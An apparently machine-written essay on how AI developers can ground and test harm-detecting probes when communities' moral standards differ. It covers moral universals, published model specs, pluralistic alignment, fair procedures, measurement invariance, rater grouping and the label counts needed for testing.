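The missing reason could come from at least five sources: a moral core that all societies share, a standard the developer publishes, the judgement of the people affected, the use of several standards at once, or a fair procedure for choosing. Two invented cases help to compare them.

In a town of 1,000 people, custom bars 150 of them from the upper well because of the families they were born into. Of the other 850, 90% accept the custom, and 90% of the barred people reject it. A woman from a barred family draws water at the upper well, and the developer has to decide whether a model should call her act wrong. In the town, 780 people (78%) would call it wrong, 765 from the families allowed to use the well and 15 from the barred families.

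In the other case, a user asks a model how to make a virus that could kill many thousands of people. He says that a hostile neighbour is about to destroy his nation and that the weapon would deter it. Most people in his nation support him.

### A shared core of morality

If every society agreed on some moral rules, a developer could build a check from those rules and use it anywhere. The best evidence that such rules exist comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019). They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to identify situations in which people gain by cooperating, such as when two people can divide a disputed field instead of fighting over it. From these situations they derived seven kinds of behaviour that they predicted every society would consider morally good.

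They tested this on anthropologists' and other observers' descriptions of 60 societies chosen to represent the world's regions. Their searches produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Coders read each paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. The table gives the results.

| Behaviour | Paragraphs calling it good | Paragraphs calling it bad | Societies where coders found it called good |
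|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 1 | 54 |
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |

Of the 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one observer wrote that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property positively.

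The low figure for dividing resources, which Curry and colleagues call fairness, doesn't show that most societies reject it. The coders counted a division only if it settled or prevented a dispute, and set aside general praise for sharing. Most of the observers weren't studying these behaviours, and the coders found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs about them. But the study has direct evidence of agreement about fairness from only nine societies, so a developer can't cite it as proof that all 60 value fairness.

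The coding also made positive results somewhat easier to get. A paragraph that only mentioned "property rights" counted as approval of them, even though the phrase may have been the observer's and not the community's. Two of the three coders had developed the theory, but the third didn't know the hypothesis, and the coders never disagreed about whether a paragraph was positive or negative. The finding that societies rarely condemn these behaviours as such therefore seems reliable.

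It is less useful for a check than it first appears, because a check needs a way to tell which value takes priority when two conflict. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies rank the seven values differently, with some putting family before the group and others the group before family, and some demanding revenge where others put the group's unity first. Their method recorded only whether a value was present, so it couldn't measure these rankings.

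The list also lacks a rule against violence, the value that most developers want to check. In a comment printed with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that someone who punches a stranger will have to answer for it in any community, yet none of the seven rules is about hitting people. He adds that people moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, which have no obvious link to cooperation. A defender could add a rule against unprovoked violence, though the core would then rest on several kinds of evidence instead of one theory. The studies in China and Mongolia suggest that people there would accept such a rule.

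A shared core works best for cases like Moe blaming the dog for eating the cake, which people in many countries call a lie. It helps little with the well, where the majority can appeal to respect for superiors and local custom, and the barred families can appeal to fairness. Curry and colleagues say that cooperation counts as bad only when it prevents some larger cooperation, so the barred families might argue that the custom divides a town that could share its water. But the study looked for each society's values and couldn't measure disagreement within a society. Curry and colleagues also note that societies varied in who could own what, and that in some, people could own other people, so universal respect for property is compatible with slavery.

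The weapon case is harder than it ought to be, because the coders in the 60-society study counted going to war to defend one's group as a way of helping it. The user could appeal to the value of helping one's group, and to bravery. He loses the argument only if the core includes a rule against killing innocent outsiders, which the coders didn't look for.

### The developer's published standard

A developer can avoid claiming universal agreement by publishing its own standard and checking the model against it. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announces a version that follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core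 Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

OpenAI defends the practice in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It argues that greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make, because many questions have no single moral answer that everyone could agree on. A public text lets people see whether a behaviour is a mistake or a choice, and argue about the choice. OpenAI also doesn't want to make very broad moral judgements, so it keeps a small set of hard rules that users and developers can't override and makes most of the rest defaults they can change.

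This answer makes the most modest claim of the five, because the company claims only that its model conforms to a document, not that it has found everyone's concept of harm. Outsiders can read the document and hold the company to it. Having a text to compare models with also makes it possible to tell when they fall short of it. OpenAI, for example, says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

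Publishing a standard doesn't give it authority over people who had no part in writing it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to its Model Spec, and the company collects public comments, but its staff approve the final text and the public has no vote.

A text also doesn't settle which cases its terms cover. To build a probe for "harm minimization", the developer still needs labelled examples, and so must decide whose labels to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a detailed commentary on the new version, observes that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already make obvious. A probe trained on those examples would leave the difficult cases open.

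The well is one of those difficult cases. In the new Spec, care includes following relevant social norms, which favours the majority, while human agency favours the woman. The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbid using its models for persecution, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines haven't changed. But the two groups would dispute whether the custom amounts to persecution. The published standard handles the weapon very well, because the red lines name biological and nuclear weapons and the user can't override them by describing a threat to his nation. The rule's one weakness is that OpenAI can rewrite it.

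### The people affected

Many democratic theorists hold that the people a decision affects should have a say in it. Jürgen Habermas proposed a stricter version, in which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and reasoned discussion. Applying this idea to a check would mean collecting labels from the people the model's judgments affect, even if they don't use the model or live near its developer. If a company uses a model to remove insults against Roma people, for example, Roma annotators would help decide what counts as an insult.

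Affected people often know things that others don't, such as what a phrase usually leads to. Even when they don't know more, they have a claim to help set the standard because the mistakes harm them. Both reasons can be lost in a majority vote, as happened with the text that nine in ten members of a smaller group called harmful.

It is hard to say who is affected without first having a standard of harm. Suppose the majority believe a barred woman's touch pollutes the well. They will say that her act affects them as much as the custom affects her. If the developer replies that going without water matters more than feeling polluted, it has ranked the two harms before consulting anyone. The affected group is also hard to limit. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that we can't know whom a decision will affect until we know the options and which one wins, so the group that should decide expands to include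 almost everyone.

In the town, giving everyone affected one vote produces the same 78% as before. The barred families win only if the developer gives more weight to those with more at stake, or lets each group veto rules that burden it. Weighting by stakes seems right here, since one group loses access to water and the other loses a privilege, but it requires someone to measure the stakes.

This answer explains better than any other why the user's compatriots can't authorise the weapon. The virus would spread across borders, and most of the people it would kill live in other countries. Their objection would count even if everyone in the user's country supported him. However, a developer that follows this approach can't use one fixed panel of annotators, because the people affected differ from text to text.

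### Several standards at once

The developer may not have to choose a single standard. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that human values have no common measure, and that developers should build systems that can represent conflicting moral frameworks instead of trying to remove disagreement. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways for a model to do this, for example when it is asked whether spitting on the street is immoral.

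A model has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Such a model would explain why many people in Beijing call spitting immoral and many in Vancouver call it only rude. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. They suggest finding these answers by surveying people, grouping similar replies and setting a minimum level of support.

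A model has steerable pluralism if it faithfully answers from a perspective someone specifies. If asked to judge as the Beijing students did, it would call spitting immoral and apply their standard to new acts.

A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Since 70% of the Beijing students called spitting immoral, a model matched to them would say so in about 70% of its replies. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

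P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and g is the group. The left side is the probability that the model gives the answer, and the right side is the share of people in the group who give it. Wu and Bodhwani stress that whichever of the three forms is chosen, somebody still has to decide whose judgements count by choosing g.

### What the three forms require of an internal check

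Researchers can test all three forms by reading a model's answers, but an internal check would need different evidence for each.

For Overton pluralism, researchers would have to show that the model can apply each view it lists. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives in one answer. A model could learn to produce such lists while representing only one of the views in any detail. To check this, researchers could train a probe on each community's labels and test whether each probe predicts that community's judgements of new acts. They would also need to find out which answers the model treats as reasonable or unreasonable, and compare this with people's judgements.

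Steerable pluralism requires evidence that the specified standard changes how the model reaches its verdict, and accurate answers aren't enough to show this. In one domain of *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares models' decisions with the policies of different organisations, models made almost equally accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended values. An internal check should therefore find that the same text crosses the boundary when the prompt names another standard, and that weakening the direction for one standard doesn't change the verdicts given under the others.

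For distributional pluralism, the developer would train probes to predict the share of annotators who choose each label, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the majority's choice. The developer would have to compare these shares group by group. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses these shares still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

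Researchers would also have to separate two reasons for a divided answer. A model that outputs "immoral" 70% of the time may represent a population that splits 70 to 30, or it may be uncertain about what the population thinks. If the probability of "immoral" moved towards 0 or 1 when the prompt included more information about the custom, that would suggest uncertainty.

Whatever form the developer chooses, the developer has to check the version of the model that people will use. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) found that current instruction tuning makes models worse at adopting different people's judgements and at matching the spread of a population's answers. A check on the base model could therefore find several standards that the released model no longer uses.

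### Where several standards run out

Using several standards is most attractive for questions such as whether spitting is rude or immoral, where a user can read two answers without needing to settle on one. It is least helpful when the model has to choose a single action. A moderation system can't both delete a message and leave it up, and a model that has described three reasonable views of a request must still carry it out or refuse.

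All three forms handle the well case poorly. Only 22% of the town would call the woman's act acceptable. If the developer required 25% support for an answer to count as reasonable, an Overton model would leave out the view that nearly all the barred families hold. A steerable model would apply whichever standard the person giving instructions chose, which may well be the town council's. A model matched to the town would condemn the woman in 78% of its replies. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model repeats common opinions more often, even when they are harmful. The research doesn't yet help much with such minorities. Wu and Bodhwani found that none of the 29 studies that met their criteria tested whether a model covers the range of views within a subgroup.

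The results are worse in the weapon case. If 1% of a population would help the user, a model that matched the population would help with about 100 of every 10,000 requests. A steerable model would help once somebody told it to take the perspective of the user's compatriots. Sorensen and colleagues avoid these results by letting developers exclude some answers and perspectives for safety, and they warn against random variation where a model's behaviour needs tight control. These limits are sensible, but the reasons for them have to come from one of the other four answers.

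### A fair procedure for choosing

People who disagree about a verdict may still agree about how to reach one. In the 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel argued that the task is to find fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true morality. One way to look for such principles is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be.

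A procedure can give the people who lose a reason to accept the result, which none of the other answers reliably does. For example, a barred family that lost would at least have had a fair hearing. A procedure also allows for correction, because people can use it again when they learn something new.

The trouble is that different procedures, all of which have some claim to be fair, can give different results. A vote upholds the custom at the well by 78 to 22. Behind the veil, each person has a 15% chance of belonging to a barred family. Suppose that being barred costs a person 10 units of well-being and that the custom is worth 1 unit to everyone else. The average result is

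0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65

so people who wanted the best average would reject the custom. If it were worth 2 units to everyone else, the average would be 1.7 − 1.5 = +0.2, and they would keep it. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people behind a veil should choose by the average. Rawls thought that they should give priority to the worst-off, in which case they would reject the custom either way. So people who agree to use a veil still have to choose between Harsanyi's rule and Rawls's, and they can't use the veil to do that without assuming one of them.

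Whether a procedure would allow the weapon depends on who takes part. A referendum in the user's country might approve it. People choosing behind a veil of ignorance that covered the whole world would almost certainly forbid it, because they would not know whether they lived in the city where the virus spread. A procedure open only to citizens would exclude most of the victims, so a fair procedure has to rely partly on the idea that the people affected should decide.

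A developer can combine these answers. It could publish an absolute rule against helping with mass-casualty weapons and justify it by the claims of those who would die. It could use several standards for manners, where a mistaken verdict is annoying but easy to correct. For customs like the one at the well, the most defensible test seems to be whether the majority can give the barred families a reason that doesn't already assume their lower status. The size of the majority isn't such a reason, and an accurate probe can't supply one.

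### Pluralism and relativism

A pluralist about values thinks there are several defensible standards for applying or ranking them. A relativist thinks a moral judgement is true or false only relative to a standard, such as a community's, and that no standard is more correct than another. The difference matters when a town's custom bars some families from its well. If the town's standard settles what is right in the town, a barred woman who calls the custom wrong is mistaken. A relativist could reply that the barred families are a community with their own standard, but would then have nothing further to offer when the two groups must share one well. A pluralist can say that the custom isn't among the defensible standards, perhaps because it rests on a false belief that the woman's touch pollutes the water.

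Isaiah Berlin, whom Sorensen and colleagues cite as a defender of pluralism, compared relativism to a difference in taste, such as one person preferring coffee and another champagne. He thought values differ in another way, because people can understand and argue about ends they don't share, and because some practices, such as slavery, find very little support when people look across many societies and long periods.

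Relativism also doesn't support the tolerance people often expect of it. Bernard Williams pointed out in 1972 that someone who infers from relativism that no society should interfere with another is treating that rule as binding on every society, which relativism doesn't allow. If the town's standard required its people to impose their custom on the next valley, a relativist could say that the valley's standard forbids this, but not that the town was wrong in any further sense.

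Surveys of what people believe can't settle whether moral relativism is true. Curry and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the more extreme versions of relativism. The results do count against the claim that societies' morals vary without limit. But a philosophical relativist could accept that all 60 societies praise bravery and still hold that bravery is good only relative to their standards. The disagreement between Beijing and Vancouver doesn't prove relativism either, since one of the groups may be wrong.

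The main difficulty for pluralists is deciding which standards are defensible without implicitly relying on one of them. Some requirements seem minimal enough for people from many traditions to accept: a standard should be consistent, change when its factual assumptions turn out to be false, and have a justification that its supporters can give to the people it burdens. However, people will disagree about how to apply even these requirements.

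### Whether pluralism is itself a local value

Critics can use premise 3 to argue against pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues, who all worked at American institutions, defend pluralism partly by saying that many modern societies value the acceptance of competing perspectives, which implies that other societies may not. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) presents pluralistic alignment as an alternative to a "Silicon Valley default", but a religious conservative in another country might see it as a politer version of the same default.

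One reply is that an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Whether there are several defensible standards doesn't depend on where people first claimed there were. This defends pluralism as a claim about values, and it is consistent with premise 3, which is only that being first isn't enough.

It doesn't protect pluralism as a policy, which requires developers to make room for standards that some communities consider false. The better reply here appeals to those communities' own interests. A community that believes its code is the only true one still has a reason to oppose letting whoever builds the models set the standard, because it will probably not be the builder. That reason is weaker for a community that controls the models, and it disappears for one that expects to stay in control.

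A pluralist policy is not neutral. Sorensen and colleagues accept that pluralism may never be completely neutral, though they think it can be fairer than giving a single answer. A pluralist policy lets a community live by its own code and has the model explain that code accurately to others, but it doesn't let a community impose its code on everyone, even if the code requires that. The pluralist has to tell such a community that it is wrong about this requirement and explain why.

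## How a check can cover more than one community

A developer who wants a check to cover several communities' standards has to find out how those standards differ before designing it. Two communities may need separate probes, one probe with two thresholds, or the same probe and threshold. Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to people in many countries, so they test for measurement invariance, which is whether the questionnaire measures the same thing in every group. Researchers have applied parts of this test to people's labels and to models' answers, but using it on probes is still only a proposal.

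### Same structure, same weights, same baseline

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a formal definition of measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is a person's answer, ξ is how strongly the person holds the value, g is the person's group, and F is the distribution of answers. If you know how strongly someone holds the value, also knowing their group should not help you predict their answer.

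To test this, psychologists usually fit a simple model to each question:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + noise

A question's loading, or weight, is how much the answer rises as the value gets stronger. If strength is measured from the average, the intercept is the answer expected from someone who holds the value with average strength. Suppose a question about chastity has the same loading in two countries but an intercept of 3 in one and 4 in the other. Two people who care equally about purity, one from each country, would then tend to give answers a point apart. A researcher who compared the countries' average answers would wrongly conclude that people in the second country care more.

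*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before. Configural invariance requires that the same questions measure the same values in each group. Metric invariance also requires each question to have the same weight in every group, and scalar invariance adds the same baseline (equal intercepts). Researchers normally want scalar invariance before they compare groups' averages.

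### Moral foundations questionnaires

Psychologists have run these tests on questionnaires about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with conflicting results. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that a short questionnaire had the same five-part structure across 30 societies, but the weights of the questions differed between Western and non-Western societies.

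The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* finds limited evidence outside the West for the five-part model of moral foundations, and notes that the model failed in a study of 27 countries. According to *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, the foundations in that study were so highly correlated that the data didn't support five separate ones. The 27-country study and the 30-society study both used short questionnaires, so questionnaire length doesn't explain why their results disagreed.

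Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) got better results with a revised questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. They split fairness into equality and proportionality and gave six questions on each foundation to 3,902 people in 19 countries. Nearly all the weights matched across countries, but many baselines (intercepts) didn't. The share that differed ranged from 5.3% for care to 39.5% for purity, also called sanctity, with loyalty at 24.6%. By convention, up to 25% is acceptable, so loyalty barely passed and purity failed. Purity scores averaged 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland, but part of that gap may reflect how people answer the questions rather than how much they value purity.

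Some researchers think strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* (2026) notes that the political scientist Christian Welzel rejects it as a requirement for comparing countries, and that his own index of values lacks it. A developer could reasonably accept approximate invariance if the remaining differences would change few verdicts.

Giving the questionnaire to the model would not help much. *GYROval* reports that response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement, accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance in language models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. It makes more sense to test the labels that people give to texts.

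### Applying the three levels to probes

Each level of invariance has a rough counterpart for probes:

| Questionnaire | Probe |
|---|---|
| Same structure | Each community's labels yield a direction that predicts its labels on new texts |
| Same weights | A direction built from one community's labels orders texts as the other community does |
| Same baseline | Both communities start to flag texts at the same score |

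This is only an analogy, because a question's loading relates a person's answer to a value the person holds, while a probe's weights relate a text's score to a model's activation. A probe can also fail at the first level just because the model has seen little text in a community's language.

Suppose that communities A and B share a direction for harm, but A flags texts that score above 5 and B flags texts that score above 3. Of 100 new texts, 8 score between 3 and 4, 7 score between 4 and 5, and the rest lie outside that range. A single probe with its threshold at 5 would match A's labels on all 100 texts and B's on 85. A threshold of 3 would match B's labels on all 100 and A's on 85, and a threshold of 4 would match A's on 93 and B's on 92. No single threshold matches both communities' labels on every text, yet the probe's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would be 1.0 for each community.

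Two communities that judge harm by the same feature can produce different directions because they set different thresholds. Suppose three texts have activations (2, 0), (4, 3) and (6, 0), and communities A and B both judge harm by the first number alone. A flags only the third text, so the difference of means gives A the direction (3, −1.5). B flags the second and third, so its direction is (3, 1.5). The cosine similarity is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees, although both directions put the three texts in the same order. Researchers should therefore test how well A's direction orders new texts that B has labelled, and compare the result with that of B's own direction, instead of relying on the angle.

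### Separating thresholds from scores

A method from educational testing, the Rasch model, estimates thresholds separately. In its simplest form,

log(p / (1 − p)) = h − t

where p is the probability that a rater flags a text, h is how harmful the text is and t is the rater's threshold. For the text that scores 4, a typical member of A has h − t = 4 − 5 = −1, so p is about 27%. For a typical member of B, h − t is 1 and p is about 73%. The model thus allows for people who don't apply their own threshold perfectly.

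Researchers have used a fuller version on hate speech. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) placed comments on one continuous scale and estimated a separate threshold for each annotator. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) then had nine language models answer the same ten questions about comments from this collection of 50,070 comments labelled by 11,143 people. A scale built only from the models' answers ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.916. But all nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human rater.

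That looks like a shared direction with different thresholds, but the thresholds also varied by topic. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their other ratings predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. If communities vary in the same way, a developer would have to compare the communities' thresholds on each topic. Sachdeva and Boudol compared models with people, not communities with one another, and the comments they used were mostly in English.

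People can also differ in more than their thresholds. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) applied invariance tests to hate speech annotators and found that their response patterns varied with age and personality. It cautions that these patterns don't directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

### How large a difference has to be

Two sets of labels from the same community will still produce slightly different probes. A developer could measure this difference by randomly splitting community A's annotators into two groups and building a probe from each group's labels. If the probes for communities A and B differ no more than these two probes do, there is no good evidence that the communities' standards differ.

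Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, ran a comparable test on models' preferences for stereotyped sentences. Ten models scored English sentences, their translations into seven languages, and reworded English versions, made mostly by translating the sentences into another language and back. Rewording changed a model's average score by about 0.008. Translation into Spanish lowered it by 0.007, which could easily be noise, and translation into Hindi lowered it by 0.030.

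Even the Hindi result doesn't show that the models are less biased in Hindi. A sentence's original score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. The models' preferences may follow a different pattern in other languages rather than weaken, and an average wouldn't show which had happened. Probes could also follow different patterns across communities, so a developer should compare their results text by text as well as by overall accuracy.

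### Three designs

The design that takes the least work is a single probe with separate results for each community. The developer tests it on new labels from both A and B, since translated labels would repeat the original community's standard. In the example, the developer would publish the 100% and 85% separately instead of an average of 92.5%. Separate results show which community the probe works poorly for, but they don't improve the probe for that community.

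A developer could instead build a probe for each community, which suits a model that applies whichever standard someone specifies. If the communities share a direction, their probes can use the same weights and differ only in the threshold, and estimating one threshold takes far fewer labels than estimating thousands of weights. The harder problem is deciding which probe to use when a member of A sends a message to a member of B. Xu and colleagues built directions for sixteen languages, but they used English labels for all of them, so their work doesn't test this design.

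The remaining design is a probe that predicts the share of people who would flag a text. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) scores such predictions from language models on how close the predicted share is to the real one and on whether the model identifies the texts people disagree about. A developer needs both measures, because a model can get the amount of disagreement exactly right and still put the majority on the wrong side. If 20% of people flag a text and the model predicts 80%, the variance p(1 − p) is 0.16 in both cases.

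A predicted share, like any overall percentage, can hide who disagrees. For example, 27% of A and 73% of B would flag the text that scores 4, but if the two communities are the same size, the predicted share would be about 50%. The developer would need to predict a share for each community, using labels from people. Replacing the people with a language model would be cheaper, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that the spread of models' labels only partly matches human disagreement.

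It makes sense to start with one probe and report its results separately for each community, then give each community its own threshold if they rank texts in the same order, and build separate probes only if they don't. Predicted shares are most useful when members of a community disagree with each other.

### Grouping people by their values

All three designs assume the developer knows which people form a community. Nationality, age and ethnicity are easy to record, but they often predict labels poorly. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes each rater's values instead. A language model read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a short description, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings.

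The researchers compared prediction errors to measure how much the description preserved. Suppose the second model's error is 1.00 with no information about the rater, 0.80 with the past ratings and 0.85 with only the description. The description then keeps 0.15 of the 0.20 improvement, or 75%. In the study's four large datasets, the best descriptions kept more than 70%. They also predicted ratings better than demographic information did in four of the five datasets that included it. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, whose demographic questions included party and ideology.

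Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups, each with one shared description. For the DICES conversations, two groups kept 60% of the usable information and predicted ratings better than the raters' countries did. The two groups differed mainly in how sensitive they were to toxicity in general, so much of the disagreement in this dataset may be about where raters set the threshold for toxicity. With four groups, each group was spread almost evenly across demographic categories.

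These are good results for predicting ratings but, as with Annotator Policy Models, a description is only a guess about why someone gave those ratings. The researchers used only English descriptions. They warn that people may not want their values exposed and suggest letting people edit their own descriptions, which would also let them correct wrong guesses.

People who rate texts alike don't necessarily share a claim to set the standard, either. The families barred from the upper well have one because the custom burdens them, whether or not they label texts alike. A developer who grouped people only by their values could split these families across several groups and miss that the model served them badly. Grouping people by values can help explain disagreement, but the developer should still report results for the people the model affects most.

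### What the labels cost

The number of labels needed to estimate a probe's accuracy to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the accuracy. The worst case is p = 0.5. For a margin of five percentage points, this gives 384.2, so the developer needs 385 fresh labels for each community, or 7,700 for twenty communities. If the developer could be sure that the accuracy was near 90%, 139 labels per community would be enough.

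These testing figures don't include the labels needed to build the probes. Comparing communities also takes more labels than measuring each one with the same margin of error. With 385 labels from A and 385 from B, the margin of error for the difference between their accuracies is about seven points. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many labels.

The formula also assumes that every label is independent, which is false if one unusually strict person labels a hundred texts. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They simulated a model that matched human raters and a worse one with 30% of its responses randomly changed, then counted the labels needed to tell them apart. For a large set of social media comments, the number rose from 500 to 2,500 when they accounted for the same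 people having labelled whole batches.

On the DICES dataset, telling the models apart took 5,000 labels when majority votes were compared, but only 1,000 when the full spread of ratings was compared. Those 1,000 labels had to include 100 raters for each of ten conversations, and ten conversations can't represent everything a harm check has to cover. The usual three to five raters per text are often too few for either comparison.

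Having more raters also helps a developer see how divided a group is internally. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for comments on which opinion stayed polarized no matter how they grouped the annotators. They found some in two datasets with five or six annotators per comment but none in DICES, which has at least 70 per conversation. This difference may be due more to the number of annotators than to the comments, because any 70 people will nearly always include three who agree. They estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough to link polarization to groups such as men and women. At that rate, 7,700 labels would cover only 385 texts.

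A developer can save money by having many people label the disputed texts and only a few label the obvious ones. It would first need a small random sample from each community to find out which texts are disputed, because a text that everyone in one community finds harmless may divide another.

### Choosing the standard after the test

A developer who can choose among several standards might test the model against all of them and publish the one it passes. Suppose a poor model has a 5% chance of passing any one community's test by luck. If the twenty tests are independent, its chance of passing at least one is

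1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The developer could then truthfully announce that the model meets a community's standard. The developer could get the same result by moving the threshold after seeing the test labels, or by regrouping the annotators until the results improve.

To prevent this, the developer could register the communities, texts, thresholds and pass marks before collecting the test labels, and let an outside body choose some of the communities. A published report of the check should disclose:

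- the word for the value in each language, and the definition and instructions the annotators received
- who wrote or chose the texts, in which language, and who checked any translations
- how the developer recruited the annotators, how many came from each community, and whose labels it removed and why
- how many people labelled each text, and how far members of the same community disagreed
- the model version, layer and method used, and when the developer fixed each threshold
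- each community's results at all three levels, including how well one community's probe ordered another's texts, with margins of error and the difference between random halves of one community
- whether the check could detect a difference that the researchers had planted, since Kumar found three programming errors that made real differences look like noise
- every community tested, including those whose standard the model failed, and any large group of users left out
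- which standard the model follows when communities disagree, who chose it, and for what reason

Outsiders can check most of this only if they have the individual labels and a code that links each person's labels. Pandita and colleagues point out that many datasets lack such codes. But these codes would also let someone infer a person's values from their labels, as value profiles do. This could endanger annotators whose neighbours or government would punish them for those values. In such cases, the developer could give the individual labels to independent reviewers and publish only the results for each group.
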